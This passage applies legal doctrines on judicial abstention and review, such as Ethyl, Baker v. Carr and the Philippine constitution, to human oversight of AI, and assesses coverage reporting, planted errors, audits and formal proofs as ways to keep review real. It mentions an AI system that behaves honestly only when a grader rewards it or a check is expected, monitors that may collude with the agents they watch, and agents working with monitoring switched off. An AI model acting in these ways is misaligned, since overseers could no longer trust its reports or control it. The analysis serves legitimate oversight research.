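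Redish also argued that the usual justifications for the doctrine would cover too many cases. Judges decide many constitutional cases without a clear governing principle, so little would remain of judicial review if they refused every case that lacked one. Doubts about their own capacity could justify refusing just as many. This argument is stronger for reviewers of AI than for courts. Judges have used the doctrine sparingly, so judicial review has not shrunk as Redish warned, but an AI system keeps improving in one domain after another, which gives its reviewer grounds to withdraw from more of them. But a reviewer can sometimes use measured catch and false-alarm rates to decide where to withdraw, while Redish thought judges had no way to draw that line.

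He recognised that a court can abdicate while appearing to review. One of his examples was *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. A reviewer who approves a database change at a glance does something similar.

Louis Henkin doubted that the political question doctrine existed. He read the Supreme Court's cases as either deciding that the other branch had acted within its powers or refusing a remedy on ordinary grounds. He objected only to courts refusing to hear a whole class of constitutional claims. His distinction is useful for AI because a company should want to know whether its reviewer found the technical work acceptable or never considered it. Wayne McCormack went further and argued that dismissing a challenge amounts to upholding what the government did. This is nearly true for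 a reviewer, since an approved change goes live whether or not anyone judged it.

Michael Tigar, a law professor writing during the Vietnam War, also denied that there was a single doctrine. *Judicial Power, the "Political Question Doctrine," and Foreign Relations* describes separate rules. Some settle the merits, some concern a court's jurisdiction, and some let a judge decline a case out of prudence. Tigar feared that combining them would weaken the legal limits on military action. In AI review, a reviewer can do similar damage by saying "too technical for me" whether they did not understand the work, had no time for it, or never opened it.

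On the side of restraint, Alexander Bickel gave four sources for judges' feeling that they lack the capacity to decide:

- The issue is strange and does not yield to principle. This applies directly to a reviewer in an unfamiliar domain.
- The issue is so momentous that it may unbalance a judge's judgment. For a reviewer, high stakes are usually a reason to keep checking, because a missed error costs more.
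- Judges worry less that officials will ignore a ruling than that officials ought to ignore it and won't. A reviewer whose system carries out nearly every correction has good reason to share this worry, since the system will carry out the mistaken corrections too.
- Judges are unelected and doubt their right to prevail over people who are. A reviewer has no such reason to give way to an AI system.

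Bickel concluded that courts need some discretion to choose when to decide. But Herbert Wechsler thought a court could decline to decide only if it read the Constitution as giving the issue to another branch, and he regarded that reading as an ordinary legal judgment. For AI, Wechsler's position suggests that a reviewer may stop judging a domain only when the organisation's rules assign it to someone or something else. A company could then withdraw its reviewer openly, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, but a reviewer could not withdraw quietly on their own initiative. Grove's point that courts kept control over who decides supports much the same conclusion.

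Mulhern defends the doctrine on different grounds. He thinks its critics wrongly assume that only judges can interpret the Constitution and that the rule of law is in danger whenever judges don't supervise other officials. In his view, all three branches share responsibility for interpreting the Constitution, and the doctrine is one way of dividing the work, though he concedes that courts have explained the division badly.

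Mulhern's defence depends on whoever takes over the question also accepting the duty that goes with it. Members of Congress swear to support the Constitution, and voters, colleagues and the press can hold them to it. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Mulhern thinks it unfair to assume that legislators' good conduct depends on supervision, but the same assumption is a reasonable precaution with a system like o3. Shared responsibility fits better when a company moves its technical decisions from an unqualified reviewer to a qualified engineer or an outside auditor, who can accept the duty and answer for it.

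## Keeping technical domains under review

A company that has no qualified engineer to take over its technical decisions, or too few for the number of decisions, can still keep some check on that work. The easiest first step is to admit that nobody is evaluating it.

### Publishing what nobody reviews

A company could publish a list of the domains where its reviewers no longer use their own judgment, and report coverage beside compliance. To do this, it needs to know which approvals reflect a reviewer's judgment. If the review screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who does not understand a change still has to pick one. A third option, "approved without judging", would let the company measure coverage from its ordinary records.

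The short report below covers the company in the worked example for the year its reviewer stopped judging technical work. It assumes that 400 of the other decisions were routine, 200 concerned policy, and the company planted 20 known errors in each domain.

| Domain | Decisions | Judged by the reviewer | Corrections carried out | Planted errors caught | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | 400 | 49 of 50 | 18 of 20 | None needed |
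| Policy | 200 | 200 | 29 of 30 | 17 of 20 | None needed |
| Technical | 400 | 0 | None issued | 0 of 20 | Automatic tests only; company will reconsider in June |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 35 of 60 | |

The compliance rate is still 97.5%, but the table now shows that it covers only 60% of the work. The last column lists the withdrawal's end date and whatever check remains.

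AI companies have published enough about their own agents for outsiders to estimate roughly how much of the agents' work people review. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate that people at OpenAI review between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal agents' coding sessions. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, of which people read at most one in a million.

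Oversight can still be good at such low coverage, because the monitors are supposed to forward the most suspicious cases, but it then depends almost entirely on the monitors choosing well. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the government under a common standard, with separate figures for each kind of work, since an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. They also want companies to list the decisions they will always reserve for people.

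Disclosure relies on reviewers knowing and admitting what they have not judged. The developer who read every line of code in an unfamiliar language would probably have counted it as reviewed. Caputo suggests looking for officials who never override an AI system, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read them. This would catch careless approval, but a reviewer can learn to wait a minute before approving, and someone who reads slowly without understanding would pass.

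Attackers could also use a detailed public list to decide where to look. So could the AI system, which matters if it behaves well only where it expects a check, as the late version of o3 tended to. A company could reduce this risk by publishing the totals and giving the breakdown to a regulator in confidence. Finally, a company that honestly reports 60% coverage looks worse than a competitor that reports only its compliance rate, so disclosure will tend to be patchy unless every company is required to make it.

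### Planted errors

A company can insert known faults into work to test whether a reviewer is really judging it. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

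The method can distinguish the two versions of year two that looked identical in the company's records, one in which the reviewer had stopped judging technical work and one in which the AI had stopped making technical errors. When the reviewer was still judging technical work, they caught two-thirds of the errors. If the company plants five technical errors, a reviewer who still catches errors at that rate will miss all five only about once in 243 attempts, while a reviewer who approves everything will miss all five every time.

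Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors there are. Suppose the company plants 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 18 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewer has found 60% of the real errors too, so there are about 30 in total, of which 12 remain undetected. This estimated total is the number of wrong decisions, the missing term in the correction rate. But if real errors are only half as easy to spot, the reviewer has found 30% of them, so there are about 60 in total and 42 remain undetected.

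Companies have begun testing their AI monitors this way. Apollo Research has inserted failures into real agent sessions to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment planted dangerous commands, but its subjects were paid testers, not the company's own reviewers.

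The main weakness is that someone has to be able to create the fault. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI tools that review research. The models caught nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of inserting a mistake. One such deletion was the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were deletions.

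Litvak drew the errors evenly from a list of 62 types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. One remedy Litvak considers is to give more weight to types that reviewers rarely catch. If reviewers catch 10% of a type, the estimated total is ten times the number they found. Litvak notes that this fails for a type nobody can catch, because the estimate is zero however many errors there are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) has a similar limit. It measures how many mistakes an AI checker finds out of 90 inserted into research papers, and leaves out any mistakes the papers already contained.

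A company planting faults in database code is in the same position. It can plant only the kinds of flaw that someone in the company has thought of, such as a missing permission check that an engineer has seen before. A more capable AI system may make more flaws that nobody there has thought of. A high score on planted errors is therefore good evidence that the reviewer is paying attention, but weaker evidence that they can judge the domain. A score of zero suggests that the reviewer is not paying attention or cannot judge the domain.

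The company also has to remove every planted fault before the work goes into use, and reviewers may look harder once they suspect a test, which would inflate the catch rate. It should also include work it knows to be correct, so that it can measure false alarms. Litvak did not measure them, so a tool that flagged everything could have scored well.

### Random audits and later outcomes

A company can have an auditor examine a random sample of real decisions instead of planting errors. This helps when reviewers have stopped checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited decisions that did not exist. The trial judge relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out. Anyone could have looked up the citations, so an auditor who checked a sample of filings would have had a good chance of finding such errors.

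An audit does not help when the auditor, like the reviewer, has no standard for judging the work. If nobody at the company can tell a safe permission design from an unsafe one, the auditor will approve the sampled designs just as the reviewer did, and a second auditor with the same training would agree. The company will then record an error rate of zero.

Even when an auditor can recognise every error, a clean sample proves less than people tend to assume. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 100 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is:

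(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If a system's error rate is 2%, a sample of 100 outputs has about a 13% chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample would not be surprising. That chance falls to 5% at an error rate of about 3%. An auditor who finds no errors in 100 outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. For a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate just under 3% would mean almost 3,000 errors a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need to check nearly 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

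The limit gets weaker if the auditor misses some errors. With a catch rate of *h*, the calculation uses *hp* in place of *p*, so the highest plausible error rate becomes roughly 3% divided by *h*. An auditor who catches half of all errors can rule out only rates above 6%, and one who catches a tenth, only rates above about 30%. If the catch rate is zero, the sample rules out nothing. Planted errors can be used to estimate *h*, but 20 of them give only a rough estimate. An auditor who finds 10 of 20 might have a catch rate as low as 27%, and the true error rate could then be as high as about 11%.

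The sample also has to be random, and people left to themselves don't choose randomly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. Most began by regrading everything, found this unworkable, and decided they should check a subset. Some wanted to check answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and others wanted to check the answers that were easiest or most fun. Looking where errors seem likely is a sensible way to find them, but the 3% limit does not apply to a sample chosen that way.

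If auditors cannot judge an AI's work when the AI produces it, they may be able to judge it later by its results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for each AI output or for a random selection, whether a person reviewed it and how much AI helped with the review. Companies would later add to the record any defects that appeared, how serious they were, and whether someone found them before or after release. Over time, a company could compare the defects in reviewed and unreviewed work.

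That comparison can mislead, because companies tend to send their riskiest work to reviewers. Reviewed code might contain more defects than unreviewed code even if the review removed half of them. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of several similar changes to review. Random selection doesn't help with defects that never come to light, such as a permission flaw that leaks records unnoticed.

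### Ethyl and the review of procedure

Overseers who cannot assess a decision can still assess the process behind it. In a case about leaded petrol, two federal judges disagreed about whether reviewing the process is enough.

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Manufacturers of lead additives and others sued, arguing that the evidence of harm was too weak. A study of seven cities, for example, had found no link between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. The agency discounted the comparison between cities because people in different cities took in different amounts of lead from other sources, such as food. It relied instead on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the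 suburbs.

A panel of three judges examined the science and ruled against the EPA by two votes to one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling by five votes to four and upheld the reduction. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* analyses the decision. Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted with the majority, but in separate opinions they disagreed about what judges should do with evidence they do not understand.

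Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He expected judges with opposing views to each give a plausible but simplistic account of the data. He thought judges would do more good by making the agency follow a process that exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public. He also complained that the EPA's record did not clearly show what steps the agency had taken and when, so the court had spent much time reconstructing them.

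Leventhal read this as a proposal that judges give up review whenever a subject was beyond their competence. He thought they had no right to do so, because Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would review how those powers were used. In his view, judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency's reasoning was rational, as they already did in patent cases, but they did not have to settle scientific questions themselves. If that proved too hard, Congress could set up specialist courts. He preferred no review at all to "a charade" that gave a court's approval without the substance of review.

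The seven-cities evidence gives Leventhal some support. A reader untrained in toxicology can see why comparing people within one city removes much of the difference in diet. A reviewer of AI could often follow an explanation at that level. Bazelon could reply that following an argument is easier than noticing what it leaves out, and that nine judges who had the same record still split five to four, partly over whether the evidence was more than speculation.

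According to the D.C. Bar, the Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which stopped courts from imposing extra procedures, such as cross-examination, on agencies. But courts kept a version of Leventhal's approach, known as hard look review. As Caputo describes it, judges check whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem, dealt with reasonable alternatives, and gave adequate reasons for changing course. In a 1983 case, for example, the Supreme Court faulted a safety agency for dropping a rule on car passenger protection without considering a requirement for airbags alone, an omission that a judge can notice without knowing how an airbag works.

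### Applying procedural review to AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that overseers of AI face the two problems that administrative law developed to handle. The party they oversee knows more than they do and may have different aims. Overseers can ask it for a full record and insist on its real reasons instead of a justification composed afterwards. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system proposes how risky another system must be before a company evaluates it fully, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. Other decisions, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, might be too important to delegate without close human control.

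Caputo presents this as a preliminary sketch. The demand for real reasons is probably the hardest part to transfer. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its output. Officials do this too, but a court can at least question them and compare their account with memos they wrote at the time.

Caputo's 2026 article responds by proposing that courts focus on the testing instead of the explanation. A government agency that relied on an AI system would keep a dossier covering the system's purpose, test results, known weaknesses and changes, and whether the people reviewing its outputs actually use their discretion. Independent auditors would verify the dossier. If the agency had met the audit standards, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.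 An update that materially changed the system's results would require notice and a revised dossier, which should keep a court from relying on tests of an old version.

This means judges don't need a standard for the technology, but the auditors still do. Caputo suggests using the agencies' own audit units, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the most important systems. In a domain where none of them can recognise an error, the audit would certify only that the agency had run its tests, and the court would defer on that basis. Caputo also concedes that the plan fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just add paperwork.

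Good procedure can lead to a bad decision. An AI agent could consider three designs, record its doubts, run every test and still choose one with a flaw that none of the tests covered, like the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. Procedure also becomes less informative once people know what the overseer looks for. Caputo observes that sophisticated actors learn to write documentation that passes review, whatever their reasoning, and training could teach an AI system to do the same.

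*Ethyl* may illustrate the reverse. The dissenting judges objected that the EPA had published its final health report on the same day as the regulations. Scientists elsewhere in the government had strongly criticised the two earlier reports but made no comment on this one. Even if the dissenters were right about the procedure, the decision has held up well, since later research confirmed that leaded petrol was a major source of lead in people's blood.

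Procedure is therefore evidence about a decision, but the strength of that evidence varies by domain. A company can measure its strength by planting errors early in the AI's work and counting how many survive the required explanations, tests and sign-offs. If most survive, the reviewer is checking the paperwork rather than the AI's work.

### From Colegrove to Reynolds

An overseer can sometimes acquire a standard it used to lack. When three justices refused to enter the "political thicket" in *Colegrove v. Green* in 1946, the populations of Illinois's congressional districts ranged from about 112,000 to 914,000. The difference was easy to calculate, but the courts had no rule about how large a difference the Constitution allowed.

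In 1962, *Baker v. Carr* allowed federal courts to hear challenges to unequal legislative districts, but it did not give them a rule for deciding those cases. The Supreme Court supplied one two years later in *Reynolds v. Sims*. In Alabama, where the case arose, some state senate districts had about 41 times as many people as others, and roughly a quarter of the population could elect a majority of either house. The Court held that states must make their legislative districts as nearly equal in population as is practicable, a rule judges could apply with census figures and simple arithmetic.

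The Court arrived at the rule only after it had begun to hear the cases, which suggests that an overseer who withdraws may lose the chance to develop a standard. But staying involved does not guarantee one, since the Court never settled on a test for partisan gerrymandering.

A workable standard can also distract from what it does not measure. The maps in *Rucho* had districts of equal population but were still extreme gerrymanders, as the computer-generated comparison maps indicated for North Carolina. Mapmakers had learned to comply with the equal-population rule while pursuing partisan advantage, which the rule did not cover.

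### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now has a standard of this kind for work too long for any person to read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens (small pieces of text). One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish them.

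Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which AI systems used for several major proofs in 2026. A small, fixed program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It rejects any step that doesn't, no matter how long the proof is, how it was found, or whether its author was trying to mislead anyone.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For Navier–Stokes, the theorem that a solution breaks down under an outside force is different from the theorem that one breaks down without any, and a reader has to see which one was formalized. A formula can also look right but mean something else because of a small convention, such as Lean's rule that subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A reader must also check that the proof uses no extra axioms. These checks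 take expertise, but far less time than reading the proof.

People can keep a technical domain under review if they can state precisely what they want and a computer can check whether the work provides it. In parts of database security, for example, a reviewer could require that no temporary staff account can ever read medical details, and have the AI supply a proof that its design meets the requirement. The reviewer would then judge the requirement, which they understand, instead of the permissions code. The proof would apply only to a formal model of the database, so an engineer would still have to confirm that the model matches the real system.

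A computer can check the arithmetic and some of the rules in tax law, but it cannot prove that an expense was reasonable. Nobody knows how to state formally what makes a loan decision fair or a research project worthwhile. In such domains, precise requirements may cover what is easy to define and leave out what people care about most, as the equal-population requirement did in districting.

### When the checker is another AI

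Where formal proof is impossible, companies often ask another AI model to check the work. This is much cheaper than human review and can cover every output. Unlike a proof checker's result, the model's verdict is a judgment that may be wrong, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that somebody must then establish whether it is correct.

In Litvak's results, pooling every system's comments raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from using different systems. But the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking together still missed seven errors, because some errors were hard for all of them. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed far fewer than one error in 100.

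Pistillo and colleagues add that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them, and that OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring switched off. A company can reduce these risks by using a checker from a different developer and keeping its controls out of the agent's reach. It can also test an AI checker with thousands of planted errors, more than any human reviewer would have time to check.

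No matter how many models check one another, the company's confidence ultimately has to rest on something people can verify themselves, such as a formal proof, a known outcome or a planted error. If a domain offers none of these, the reviewer can judge a second AI's approval no better than the first AI's opinion.

### A duty to review

All of these methods leave an overseer free to stop reviewing. The Philippines tried to take that freedom away from its courts with a new constitutional clause on judicial power, which Labastilla, in the Philippine Law Journal, calls a "child of martial law". Under Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972, the government repeatedly argued that its acts raised political questions. Former Chief Justice Roberto Concepcion, who sponsored the clause, complained that this argument had succeeded in cases where the government had no legal defence.

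The 1987 constitution requires courts to settle actual disputes over legal rights and to determine whether any branch of government has committed a "grave abuse of discretion". This test is lenient because judges need only decide whether an official went far outside the limits of their discretion, not whether the official chose well. A separate clause lets any citizen ask the Supreme Court to review whether the facts justified a declaration of martial law, and the Court must decide within 30 days.

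That procedure faced a serious test in 2017, after President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law in Mindanao. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines, members of the House of Representatives filed a petition on June 5, although the Senate had found no compelling reason to revoke the declaration. The Court upheld the declaration on July 4, within the deadline. It asked whether the President had sufficient facts to act on, without trying to establish that he was right.

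The duty has not stopped the Court from refusing review, however. *Creating Political Questions* (Gatmaytan, 2025) lists three areas in which it has done so "contrary to constitutional design": martial law, disclosure of the President's health, and the President's power to certify that a bill is urgent. Martial law may still be on the list after 2017 because a court can hear a case but defer so heavily that a critic sees little difference from refusing it.

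A company could adopt a similar rule for its reviewers. Anyone who receives a technical decision would have to judge it, refer it to someone who can, or block it, and could not approve it just because the AI knows more. Reviewers would also need a modest test they can apply, such as whether the agent exceeded its instructions, skipped a required check, or touched files it had no reason to open. A deadline would expose cases that nobody had dealt with, and it should cover the response as well as the review. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

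A duty to decide every case doesn't give reviewers the competence or time to do so. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers under such a duty would probably start approving without looking, which is Leventhal's charade. To prevent this, the company would have to hire more qualified reviewers or let its agents do only as much as the reviewers can judge. The second option would slow the agents down, and a company that accepts longer waits may fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic has already reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.
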